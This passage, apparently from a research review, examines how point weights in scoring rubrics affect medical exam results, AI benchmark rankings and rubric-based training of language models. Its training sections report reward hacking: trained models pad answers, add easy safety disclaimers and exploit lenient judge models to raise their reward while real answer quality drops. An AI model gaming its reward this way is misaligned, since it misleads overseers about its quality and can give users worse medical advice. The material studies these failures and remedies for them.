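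Researchers applied four scoring models, ranging from complex expert weights to almost none, to three administrations of Canada's licensing exam. Reliability and pass rates were similar under all four, and very few candidates moved between pass and fail. The researchers concluded that experts would do better to spend their time on other parts of the test.

Homer and colleagues object that statistics for a whole cohort can hide what happens to individuals. They re-scored the first part of the final-year exam at the University of Leeds, which about 267 students took. It had 13 stations, each typically with a 13-item checklist. One set of scores used the experts' weights, and the other gave every item one point. Examiners also graded every performance as a whole, and each set's pass mark was the checklist score that corresponded to a grade of "borderline".

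Reliability was almost the same, at 0.69 with the experts' weights and 0.68 with one point per item. The result changed for eight students (3%), of whom five passed only with one point per item and three only with the experts' weights. Students who did not pass had to take 12 more stations, so nobody failed the degree on this result alone. Homer and colleagues estimate that the choice of weights changed the decision for about 30% of borderline students, assuming that the borderline group is a tenth of the cohort and includes all eight students. They found 28% in an earlier year.

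The Leeds comparison also changed more than the weights. Some items had three levels, such as 0, 2 and 4 points for exploring the strain on a patient's carer. The simpler scheme scored these levels 0, 0 and 1, so an adequate performance earned nothing. Some of the eight changes may therefore come from the loss of partial credit. The best evidence for the experts' weights is that checklist scores using them shared slightly more variance with the examiners' overall grades (53% against 51% at the median station). That difference may also come from partial credit, since both partial credit and overall grades reflect how well a student did something.

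Homer and colleagues conclude that professional judgment about weights produces more valid results. A study at another medical school shows why reliability can't settle whether they are right. Park, Lineberry and colleagues (2016), in *Differential Weighting for Subcomponent Measures of Integrated Clinical Encounter Scores*, used results from 359 final-year students and asked the faculty how much the students' written notes should count relative to their work with the patient. The faculty wanted the notes to carry 60% to 70% of the weight, but reliability was highest at 40% to 50%. Neither answer is wrong, because the faculty were considering what a doctor needs to do well, while reliability depends on how consistently the scores separate students.

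A trial at the University of Maribor in Slovenia shows how much the two aims can differ. In *Effects of differential time and difficulty weighting* (Mihevc, Masnik and colleagues, 2022), ten student tutors assessed 55 third-year students on a 36-item examination of the heart and circulation. The tutors gave each performance an overall grade and marked it on two checklists that had the same items but different weights. The exam board had weighted one checklist by importance. The other used a formula that multiplied the time an item takes by its difficulty, so slow items that earlier students had often missed or done badly earned the most points.

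Scores from the formula correlated at 0.62 with the overall grades, compared with 0.50 for scores from the board's weights. The difference is probably real, since a standard test for two correlations from the same students gives a p-value of about 0.03. The formula more heavily penalized four students who had done well on the board's checklist by rushing or skipping slow items.

The formula also made some odd choices, as these items show.

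| Item | Board's points | Formula's points |
|---|---|---|
| Disinfect hands at the start | 3 | 0.5 |
| Gain the patient's consent | 2 | 0.5 |
| Explain the findings to the patient | 2 | 1 |
| Examine the arteries of the legs | 8 | 11 |
| Inspect and feel the abdomen | 8 | 13.5 |

Asking for consent took the tutors about two seconds and students almost never forgot it, so the formula gave it very little weight. A low weight may improve a score meant to predict an examiner's overall impression, but it's no reason to think consent matters only a quarter as much as the board believed. The same caution applies to any rubric whose author tunes the weights to match an overall rating.

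### Re-scoring AI outputs

Several developers of AI benchmarks have checked whether their rankings depend on their weights, and they usually found a high rank correlation between the original and reweighted rankings. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), for example, describes a score with four equally weighted dimensions. Across 200 random sets of weights, the correlation with the original ranking averaged 0.96 and never fell below 0.93.

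Random weights are a mild test because they scatter around equal weights and rarely reflect clear priorities. *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026), a benchmark on plant disease, includes a more realistic test. Its standard score gives 50% of the weight to identifying the disease, 30% to practical advice and 20% to safety. An alternative for systems that advise growers without supervision raises safety to 50%. The resulting ranking of models still correlated at least 0.92 with the standard one, although the safety-heavy weights changed the ranking more than advice-heavy or equal weights did.

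Two rankings can be highly correlated and still differ near the top. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how far models change the tone of their claims when asked, reports a Kendall's tau of 0.929 between its published ranking and one with equal weights, which is the value when a single pair among eight models swaps places. The same four models ranked highest under every combination of weights tested, but the order of the top three varied. DeepSeek-V3.2 came first in the published ranking, while Gemma-3-27B came first on one component alone.

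*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) found a similar result with a Korean writing rubric. The rubric has 16 criteria, worth up to 40 points for content, 10 for organization and 50 for expression. Giving these three dimensions equal weight raised organization from a tenth of the score to a third. Essays by all four language models still outscored the students' essays on average, but Solar and Llama 3.1 changed places. In *MedEvoEval* (2026), a test of simulated doctors, the model GLM-5 came first under five different penalties for using up time and tests, while the order of the other three models depended on the penalty.

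An additive score changes linearly with each weight, so researchers can calculate the exact weight at which two outputs swap places. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests whether models can rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, does this for editability, which carries 25 points by default. For GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, a specialized setup beats a direct one until editability makes up nearly half of the rubric. For MiniMax-M3, the two setups swap places almost exactly at the default weight, so a small change in it can change which setup ranks higher.

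The same calculation can be done for the ibuprofen rubric. The first author gave brevity 2 points, and it would have to be worth more than 9, the total for warning signs and mechanism, for the short answer to win. The second author gave brevity 8 points, and it would have to be worth less than 3 for the long answer to win. Small adjustments to either rubric would leave its ranking unchanged, so each author could truthfully call the result robust while disagreeing with the other about which answer is better. How much a sensitivity test reveals therefore depends on the range of opinions it includes, and none of these studies took its alternative weights from other specialists.

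### Weights from pairwise comparisons

When weights change a ranking, researchers need a separate judgment of which answer is better to tell which ranking is right. Yang and colleagues tested their pairwise method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, on six sets of answer pairs that included such judgments.

The method turns each of the language model's preferences into a fixed ratio. In the example below, the ratio is 3, and the model ranks naming the risk above warning signs, and warning signs above brevity.

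| | Names the risk | Lists warning signs | Is short and plain | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the risk | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.58 |
| Lists warning signs | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.28 |
| Is short and plain | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.14 |

Each row compares one criterion with the others. No set of weights can match every entry. If naming the risk is worth three times as much as warning signs, and warning signs three times as much as brevity, then naming the risk should be worth nine times as much as brevity, but its entry in the table is three. The method uses a compromise, the principal eigenvector of the table. One way to find it is to start with equal weights, multiply each entry in a row by the current weight of the criterion in that column, and add up the row. The three totals, rescaled to sum to 1, become the new weights, so a criterion gains more from being preferred to a heavily weighted criterion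 than to a lightly weighted one. The first round gives 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13, and further rounds converge on the values shown.

If the model's preferences had been circular, all three weights would have been equal. When the comparisons contradict one another too much, the program prompts the model to re-evaluate every pair and keeps the new comparisons only if they are more consistent.

The model ranks the criteria, and the researchers choose a ratio that sets how far apart the weights are. With a ratio of 2, naming the risk would count 2.5 times as much as brevity instead of 4.3 times. Yang and colleagues chose the ratio separately for each benchmark, which could make the results look slightly better than they should. The effect is probably small, since accuracy hardly changed at ratios of 2 or more.

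In the main test, the judge model's verdicts stayed the same and only the weights changed. The table shows how often the higher-scoring answer was also the one labelled better. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Benchmark | What the labels mainly reflect | Equal weights | Model assigns numbers | Model assigns importance levels | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | Preference on hard cases with misleading surface features | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.795 |
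| ResearchQA | Human preference between scholarly answers | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | Factual and logical correctness | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench, chat | Subtle differences in content | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | Subtle differences between chat answers | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.816 | 0.818 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | Obeying exact instructions | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.746 | 0.762 |

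Weights derived from pairwise comparisons beat equal weights on all six benchmarks by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, so the choice of weights can improve a ranking slightly. On ResearchQA, even the best weights agreed with human preferences on only 61% of pairs. Most of the remaining disagreement must come from something else, such as missing criteria, wrong verdicts or differences of taste.

The middle columns compare ways of asking for weights. When the model gave every criterion a number in one reply, its weights did worse than equal weights on two benchmarks. When it chose levels such as "essential" or "optional", the method from *Rubrics as Rewards*, its weights did better than the numbers on five of the six. This gives some support to PRBench's practice of choosing a severity level first, though the evidence comes from a language model and not from lawyers or accountants. Asking for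 one comparison at a time also seems to help. When the model compared all the pairs in a single reply, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 0.758, slightly below equal weights.

Much of the gain may have little to do with importance. One competing method ignores importance and only reduces the weight of criteria that the same answers tend to meet. Averaged over the six benchmarks, it achieved about three-fifths of the improvement that pairwise comparisons did. Equal weights seem to do badly partly because they count the same content several times, as happens when a criterion is split. A rubric author could fix much of that by merging overlapping criteria, without deciding how important each one is.

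The gains also varied with the judge. With the same weights, hard chat accuracy rose by 1.3 points when Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the judge and by 4.6 points when GLM-5.1 was. Pairwise weights did slightly worse than equal ones in one case, on ResearchQA with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

These weights also reflect priorities, because Yang and colleagues told the model how to compare criteria. It should rank anything the user explicitly asked for above general quality, and prefer one criterion to another only if the user's question gives a reason. This probably helps explain why the largest gain came on precise instructions. For the ibuprofen question, the model would probably put naming the risk first, since the user asked whether the two drugs are safe together. The user didn't ask for warning signs or a short answer, so the model might well rate those two as equal, which neither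 of the two rubric writers who disagreed about them would accept.

Yang and colleagues warn that in fields such as healthcare a language model may not know enough to judge which criteria matter, and they suggest adding comparisons from experts. Their experiments can't show whether experts would do better, because they removed any weights that came with the rubrics and so didn't test points set by specialists.

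### Reward gain and the judge model

A criterion's effective weight also depends on how clearly the judge model can tell whether an answer meets it. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measure this with what they call reward gain, the judge's average score for answers that truly meet a criterion minus its average score for answers that don't. A criterion's influence is then

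influence = weight × reward gain

Suppose a judge correctly passes 95% of the answers that name the ibuprofen risk and wrongly passes 5% of those that don't, for a reward gain of 0.90. The criterion "Is short and plain" is vaguer, so the judge might pass 70% of the answers that deserve it and 25% of those that don't, for a gain of 0.45. The second author gave both criteria 8 points, but the judge's errors would reduce them to 7.2 and 3.6, so brevity would count half as much as naming the risk.

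Fan and colleagues found that such differences are large, at least for a weak judge. When Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, gave yes-or-no verdicts, the gain averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37. Some of that variation is probably noise, because they calculated each gain from the answers to a single prompt.

Fan and colleagues rescaled the judge's scores so that every criterion had the same gain, and this mostly made the rankings worse. They used the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. When the judge gives good and bad answers nearly the same score on a criterion, dividing by that small difference also magnifies the judge's random errors. A low gain can therefore help by limiting the influence of a criterion that the judge can't assess well.

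The table compares three sets of weights on PointRubric, a dataset that records which criteria each answer actually meets. The dataset's own weights give "hard" criteria 3 points and "soft" ones 1. The other two sets are equal weights and weights learned by a small neural network. The table shows the percentage of groups of answers ranked entirely correctly, for two judges and five ways of turning the judge's scores into a total.

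| What the total adds up | Mistral-7B: equal | Supplied | Learned | Qwen3.6-27B: equal | Supplied | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 75.82 | 75.82 | 76.20 | 81.57 | 80.81 | 81.38 |
| Yes-or-no verdicts | 30.71 | 32.05 | 32.82 | 56.81 | 58.54 | 62.00 |
| Probabilities of "yes" | 74.47 | 74.47 | 75.05 | 81.38 | 80.42 | 81.96 |
| Results against the other answers | 70.63 | 70.25 | 72.17 | 78.69 | 79.08 | 79.08 |
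| Scores with extremes cut off | 80.23 | 79.85 | 81.65 | 81.00 | 81.38 | 82.92 |

Compared with equal weights, the supplied weights lowered accuracy in four of the ten settings, raised it in four and left it unchanged in two. Fan and colleagues conclude that using importance directly as a weight isn't reliable. But the changes are small. The percentages imply about 520 groups, so the net number judged correctly changed by no more than nine. The supplied weights raised accuracy for both judges when the score was a sum of yes-or-no verdicts, as it is in HealthBench and PRBench. Yes-or-no scoring does badly overall because it produces many ties, and unequal weights break some of them.

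The result also doesn't show whether a hard criterion deserves three times the points of a soft one. The experiment used the supplied weights to calculate the correct ranking, so a perfect judge using those weights would have scored 100% whatever the ratio. When the supplied weights fail to beat equal ones, the cause is the judge's errors, not the priorities behind the weights.

Learned weights did better than equal ones in nine of the ten settings and worse by a single group in the other. The network was trained on the judge's scores and the correct order for a separate set of answers, so it could put more weight on criteria that the judge assesses well. Those weights partly correct for one judge's weaknesses, and another judge might need different ones. They also require labelled data, and Fan and colleagues warn that they can overfit. Replacing Mistral with the stronger Qwen model usually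 helped much more than changing the weights. With raw scores and equal weights, for example, it raised accuracy by almost six points.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that scores become less sensitive to weights as the number of criteria grows, especially if the criteria are correlated, as the theorems on equal weights predict. In the Leeds exam, for example, changing the weights altered 192 (about 5.5%) of the pass decisions at single stations, but only 3% of the decisions on the whole exam for the same students. The number of criteria may not be the only cause, since single stations may also have had more borderline performances.

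A rubric for one AI answer is about as long as the checklist for one station. Different weights can therefore change the order of two answers to the same question, even when the ranking of models over thousands of questions is stable. But adding questions won't correct a priority that all the rubric writers share.

The results also depend on how close the competitors are and how strictly the researchers count a change. Canadian pass rates barely moved because most candidates were far from the pass mark, while the Leeds estimate of 30% covers only students near it. The same data can look reassuring or alarming depending on the measure. In one of Fan and colleagues' tests, with six answers to each prompt, Mistral put 86% of pairs in the right order but got the complete order right for only 15% of prompts.

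The studies also disagree because they use different standards for a correct ranking. The US exam compared scores with knowledge tests and written notes, while the Slovenian trial compared them with an examiner's impression. Yang and colleagues used preferences, factual correctness and how well instructions were followed, and Fan and colleagues used the dataset's own points. Weights that do well by one standard may do badly by another, as the 0.5 points for consent show.

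User preference is a limited standard for professional rubrics because people can't easily prefer an answer for a warning they don't know they need, though developers can collect preference data cheaply and in large amounts. If most users chose the short ibuprofen answer over the long one, weights fitted to their choices would favour the second author, and accuracy on that data would rise. That would not weaken the first author's objection that some of those users needed to know the signs of a bleeding stomach.

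## What models learn from the points during training

Re-scoring studies apply different weights to the same answers. During training, the weights usually stay fixed, and the model's answers shift towards whatever earns points most easily. An imbalance in the weights that barely affects a ranking can therefore have a large effect on what the model learns.

### An audit of presence and absence criteria

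In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied cases where training raises the reward but not the quality it is meant to measure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public dataset in which language models, not specialists, write the criteria and set the weights.

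A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the judge has to check for each one. Criteria that check whether something is present carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check whether something is absent carried 8.6%. The rest fitted neither group. In HealthBench, whose physicians can deduct points, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that the imbalance arises because an author can list the facts an answer needs but not every way it could mislead. Scoring schemes can add to the imbalance. For example, the prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* caps pitfalls at 2 points.

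The table shows how often the model met each kind of criterion before and after medical training. The last column is the change multiplied by that kind's share of the weight, which gives the percentage points it added to the total score.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: facts, lists and topics | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% | +10.2 |
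| Presence: safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +2.9 |
| Presence: style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +0.6 |
| Absence: no incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +0.1 |
| Absence: specific things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

Overall, the model met 42.5% of presence criteria after training, up from 27.6%, while the figure for absence criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%.

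Three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compared the quality of the trained and untrained models' answers without using the rubric. They judged each pair in both orders and rated every answer from 1 to 7.

| | Completeness | Factual correctness | Conciseness | Relevance | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.56 | 4.85 | 5.71 | 5.91 | 5.76 | 4.91 |
| After training | 5.63 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 4.82 | 5.61 | 3.89 |

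The same three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

### Completeness, warnings, brevity and tone

Completeness accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how easily a model can earn those points. It edited a model's pre-training-run answers to 300 medical questions and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, and adding correct material that nobody had asked for added 22.7. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. The medical rubrics had around 30 criteria each, so the most important advice was a small part of the total.

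In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, more complete answers, meaning those that met more presence criteria, also contained more incorrect claims. This seems to be because they contained more claims overall, since the share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the presence criteria.

Safety disclaimers had only 8.4% of the weight but produced more than a fifth of the rise in score. They are easy to learn, since advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer. The safety rating nevertheless fell slightly. A criterion that requires only that a warning be present gives full credit even if the warning comes so late that the reader may never reach it. In one answer printed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. HealthBench's haemophilia rubric avoids this problem by requiring the instruction to call for help in the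 first one or two sentences.

Conciseness declined the most, falling by almost three points out of seven as the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Each added fact could earn points, and the added length usually wasn't penalized. A length penalty doesn't help if its threshold is too high. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used one in training that began at 4,096 tokens (word fragments) and rose to half the maximum reward at 8,192. The trained model's answers averaged 11,700 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens, so the penalty would not have applied to a typical answer.

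Style criteria had more weight than safety disclaimers but contributed much less to the rise in score. The untrained model already met over half of the style criteria, which left less to gain. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that models can satisfy these criteria with long, heavily formatted answers, but meeting them was only weakly correlated with length (0.11, compared with 0.42 for disclaimers). The audit can't show how tone changed, because it groups tone with clarity and formatting, and none of the judges' ratings covers it.

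### Whether the trained answers were worse

The ratings made without the rubric also encode priorities. Judges had instructions to score an answer with several errors among many items below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness counts errors instead of measuring their share, so a longer answer scores lower at the same error rate. The conciseness and relevance ratings both penalize padding. The second ibuprofen author would probably approve of these instructions, but the first might not.

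Changing the judges' instructions can reverse the result. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on the same medical data with several rewards. One version wrote answers nearly three times as long as the untrained model's. It won 20.7% of comparisons with the untrained model under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, but 88.6% under another team's. Ryu and colleagues didn't report how the standard rubric reward performed under the second set of instructions, so the finding that ordinary rubric training makes answers worse than no training may depend partly on what the judges were told.

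Criteria written by physicians provide better evidence. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, with an ordinary weighted sum and tested it on HealthBench. On the criteria written for individual conversations, its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On the physicians' consensus criteria, which assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the fall came early, with the score dropping from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

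A language model graded these answers too, though it agreed with physicians almost as closely as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on the benchmark's measure). The drop was smaller with a judge from the same family as the training judge, from 78.0 to 69.8, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

The effect also depends on the task. On a separate set of general criteria for focus and relevance, training lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. Neither paper includes training on legal or financial rubrics.

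### Faults of the judge model

Some of the damage came from judges giving credit for criteria that answers didn't meet. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each experiment with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the model had just begun to receive credit for were rejected by all three reference judges.

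With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The judge made three kinds of mistakes in roughly equal numbers. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion with several requirements, treated implied claims as stated, or accepted the right topic in place of the exact claim.

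A better judge reduced the decline in the overall quality rating from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Judge errors therefore seem to explain more than half of the decline. The better judge still made mistakes, so the rubrics don't explain all of the remaining decline.

### Reweighting alone

If the imbalance between presence and absence criteria caused the padding, giving absence criteria more weight should reduce it. Ryu and colleagues tested this as a comparison for their own method. They told the training judge to raise the weight of each absence criterion until the penalty for breaking it was at least as large as what the answer could gain by meeting more presence criteria. The table compares this reward with three others. Precision is the percentage of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

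| Reward | Rubric coverage | Precision | Wins against untrained model | Length (characters) | Wins on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 | 7.1% |
| Heavier absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 | 6.3% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 | 18.5% |
| Coverage combined with precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 | 74.1% |

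The heavier weights made almost no difference to length, and precision fell slightly. One likely reason is that most padding doesn't break any listed criterion. If a rubric requires only that an answer not invent eligibility rules, a padded answer that invents none still earns all the extra points. The judge also chose new weights for each answer, which may have added noise because the same criterion could count differently in two answers to the same question.

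*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a different set of weights. It tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, which were 13.5% of the total, and gave zero to formatting and duplicate criteria and −1 to criteria about needless tests. If the original weights were equal, these changes would have raised critical criteria from about 14% of the positive points to 38%. The table shows the results of this reweighting and several others.

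| Training reward | Physicians' consensus criteria | Conversation-specific criteria | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
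| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Reweighting alone did no better than the ordinary sum, and the answers became slightly longer. A model could still make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting enough of the others. But neither experiment used points set by specialists, and a larger change, such as giving absence criteria half of the total points, might work better.

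### Remedies beyond reweighting

Adding a missing criterion helped more. The criterion in the table requires the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It made up between a sixth and a third of the enlarged total and raised the score on the physicians' criteria by 8 points. Part of that gain is unsurprising, because the new criterion covers much the same thing as the physicians' criteria.

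Ryu and colleagues had less success with two added criteria, one requiring every part of an answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. Almost any long answer fails both, so these criteria probably had little effective weight. The untrained model's answers failed the successful criterion 54% of the time, so that criterion could separate better answers from worse ones.

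The all-or-nothing groups apply threshold scoring within each part of the task. The criteria for deciding how urgent a case is, for example, earn their combined points only if the answer meets all of them. A model can't offset a missed emergency with easier criteria from the same group, though it still can with points from other groups. This grouping recovered about a third of the loss without rewording any criteria. In the full method, called ProRubric, a language model rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. Even with this method, the trained model stayed well below its untrained score on the physicians' criteria, and its answers were still more than three times as long.

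Ryu and colleagues' own method, FORK, makes every unnecessary or incorrect sentence lower the reward. It first matches each sentence to the criteria it helps to meet. Sentences that serve the same criterion share one unit of credit, so three versions of the same warning get a third each, and a sentence with too little credit counts as unnecessary. A separate check decides whether each sentence is correct. The reward then combines precision with coverage, the weighted share of criteria met:

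reward = 2 × coverage × precision ÷ (coverage + precision)

The long answer covers 22 of 24 points under the first ibuprofen author's weights, and the short one covers 15. If every sentence in the short answer is necessary and correct, its reward is 0.77. The long answer earns a higher reward as long as at least two-thirds of its sentences are necessary and correct. The method therefore discourages padding while still rewarding the warning signs this author values.

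FORK won 68.0% of comparisons with the untrained model on medical questions and 61.5% on science questions. Its advantage may be somewhat overstated, since the judges' instructions reward the same qualities as the method. FORK lost some coverage on the medical questions, but a version that gave coverage slightly more influence matched the standard reward's coverage with answers about half as long.

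### Errors that no criterion covers

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether medical rubrics penalize mistakes that the rubric writers didn't anticipate. The researchers took answers by OpenAI's o3 model and had another language model insert one error into each, without reference to the rubric. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. The researchers then scored the original and altered answers with the benchmark's own rubric.

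In one pair, about a child's ear infection, the edited answer suggested aspirin instead of paracetamol or ibuprofen. In children, aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness. Twelve clinicians and medical students reviewed a sample of 117 pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

On all three benchmarks tested, the most common result was a tie between the original and the faulty answer. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the faulty one did. HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark based on clinicians' conversations with AI, did little better than chance. It has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in the HealthBench sample. The rubrics were especially poor at detecting errors in doses and numerical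 thresholds, even though reviewers unanimously judged the sampled errors of this kind serious.

Changing the weights can't break most of these ties. Unless differences in the verdicts happen to cancel out, tied answers got the same verdict on every criterion, so they would score equally under any weights. The judge model could have caused some ties by overlooking an error that a criterion covered. But ties were also the most common result when two other judge models regraded part of the HealthBench sample, so most ties are more likely due to missing criteria.

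Farrow and colleagues also tried adding a criterion for each type of error. The new criteria caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but they often flagged real studies as invented too. A fact-checker that searched for evidence flagged the inserted error in about 78% of 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, though some of those answers may have contained real errors.

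The study didn't train a model, but in training, two answers that differ only in a wrong dose that no criterion mentions would receive the same reward, so training would not favor the correct one.

### Length penalties added to the score

A benchmark can also discourage padding by lowering the scores of long answers after the judge adds up the points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 and the HealthBench Professional paper as examples of evaluations that now penalize longer answers. Such a penalty is in effect a weight on brevity that the benchmark's designers add to every question, whatever the rubric authors decided.

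Whether the trained models outscore the untrained one depends on the size of the length penalty. A benchmark could deduct a fixed number of percentage points for every 1,000 characters. Based on the conversation-specific scores and lengths in the table above, the model trained on the ordinary weighted sum would score below the untrained model if the deduction exceeded 0.63 points. The ProRubric model would score below it only if the deduction exceeded 1.24 points.

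A deduction of 1 point per 1,000 characters would therefore reverse the first comparison but have almost no effect on the ibuprofen dispute. On a rubric with 24 positive points, each point deducted equals about a quarter of a rubric point, and the long answer leads by seven under the first author's weights. The deduction would also do little to discourage longer answers in training. If naming an extra item takes 100 characters and earns 7.3 points, the penalty removes only 0.1.

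A larger penalty would shorten answers more, but it would penalize a necessary warning as much as padding. It would also count brevity twice wherever the rubric's author had already given it points. Shorter answers also aren't necessarily better. The lower length limit in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shortened answers by 42% but raised the score on the physicians' criteria by only about one point.

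## How weights are reviewed, calibrated and adjusted

Most published reviews of expert rubrics test whether the criteria are correct or whether the judge model applies them properly. Few test the point values. Ordering calibration is an exception because it compares the points with a panel's votes, but a language model cast those votes. Other projects tie the weights to medical evidence, apply a threshold before summing the points, fit the weights to people's choices, or let them change during training.

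### Evidence and independent review

Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese benchmark published in 2026, has one of the most careful review procedures. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* describes a team of 14 clinicians from seven hospitals. Seven wrote the criteria, three checked the evidence behind them, two settled disputes, and two advised on the scope of the tasks and the rules for writing criteria. All 14 declared any conflicts of interest involving the models under test, related products and the organizations that write guidelines. A physician with a direct conflict could not take part in the final decision on the affected criterion. The team fixed the weights before testing any model, so nobody could adjust them in response to the results.

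These rules guard against real problems, such as a physician awarding too many points for citing a guideline that he or she helped to write. In the scenarios built from patients' laboratory reports, about a third of the positive criteria require an answer to state the rule that applies and name a source, although the prompts didn't ask for sources. A model could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose points for not citing a guideline. On average, the ten models earned 16.5% of the points for these criteria, compared with 36.6% for applying the evidence to the patient. The paper's justification is that a named source lets a clinician verify the advice. That is a reasonable priority, but a patient might not share it, and declarations of interest can't reveal a preference that all 14 clinicians have in common.

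The benchmark's other two checks don't test the points either, so a criterion could pass both whether it carries 2 points or 10. In one, a program compares each medical claim with a library of about 40,000 documents and reports the criterion as verified, insufficiently supported or not applicable to the patient. In the other, three senior physicians graded 1,296 criteria, and their majority verdict matched the judge model's 94.5% of the time.

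Nearly a quarter of the 6,411 criteria in Med Evidence Bench describe safety-critical errors, and each carries a penalty. The size of the penalty doesn't affect the main score, because an answer with even one of these errors earns nothing for that question. It affects only a separate safety score. Positive points matter more than they do in HealthBench, where every conversation counts equally. Med Evidence Bench adds up the points across all questions before dividing, so questions with more points have more influence on the result. Laboratory scenarios make up 24% of the questions but 43% of the points.

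*GAPS* criticizes HealthBench for weighting criteria without a transparent rationale and tries to derive priorities from evidence instead. A language-model agent wrote its rubrics for 92 questions about lung cancer by searching a clinical guideline and the research behind it. The agent followed GRADE, a system that guideline panels use to rate the certainty of medical evidence. It consulted guidelines first, then systematic reviews, then randomized trials and finally observational studies. It sorted what it found into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have elements, and possible errors by how much harm they could do.

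A reader can therefore trace why an element is in the rubric, but not why it has its weight. The paper gives the weights of the three tiers only as symbols, without their values or a reason for the ratios between them. Some questions have no must-have elements, and at least one has 15. Five senior clinicians checked the judge models' verdicts and agreed with 90% of them, but the paper reports no test of whether clinicians would have assigned the same tiers.

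Better evidence would not determine the ratios between point weights. Large trials may show that a drug has a modest benefit, while a few case reports suggest that it is occasionally fatal. The benefit is more certain, but the warning may deserve more points. Clinical trials also cannot determine how much completeness a reader should give up for a shorter answer. To discourage padding, GAPS applies a small penalty to text that matches none of the positive elements, but this also penalizes useful points that the agent left out of the rubric.

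Shah and colleagues' study of medical notes came closer to testing the points themselves, because it required each rubric to score its author's favorite note above the least favorite. This catches gross mistakes, but almost any weights would score a good note above a bad one. A harder test would compare answers with equal totals. Under the first ibuprofen author's weights, naming the risk earns 8 points and telling the user to stop the prescribed drug loses 8, so an answer that does both scores the same as an answer that does neither. If the author doesn't consider those two answers equally good, at least one of the weights is wrong. Like swing weighting, this test makes the author compare concrete changes to an answer, and it doesn't require a panel.

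### Thresholds

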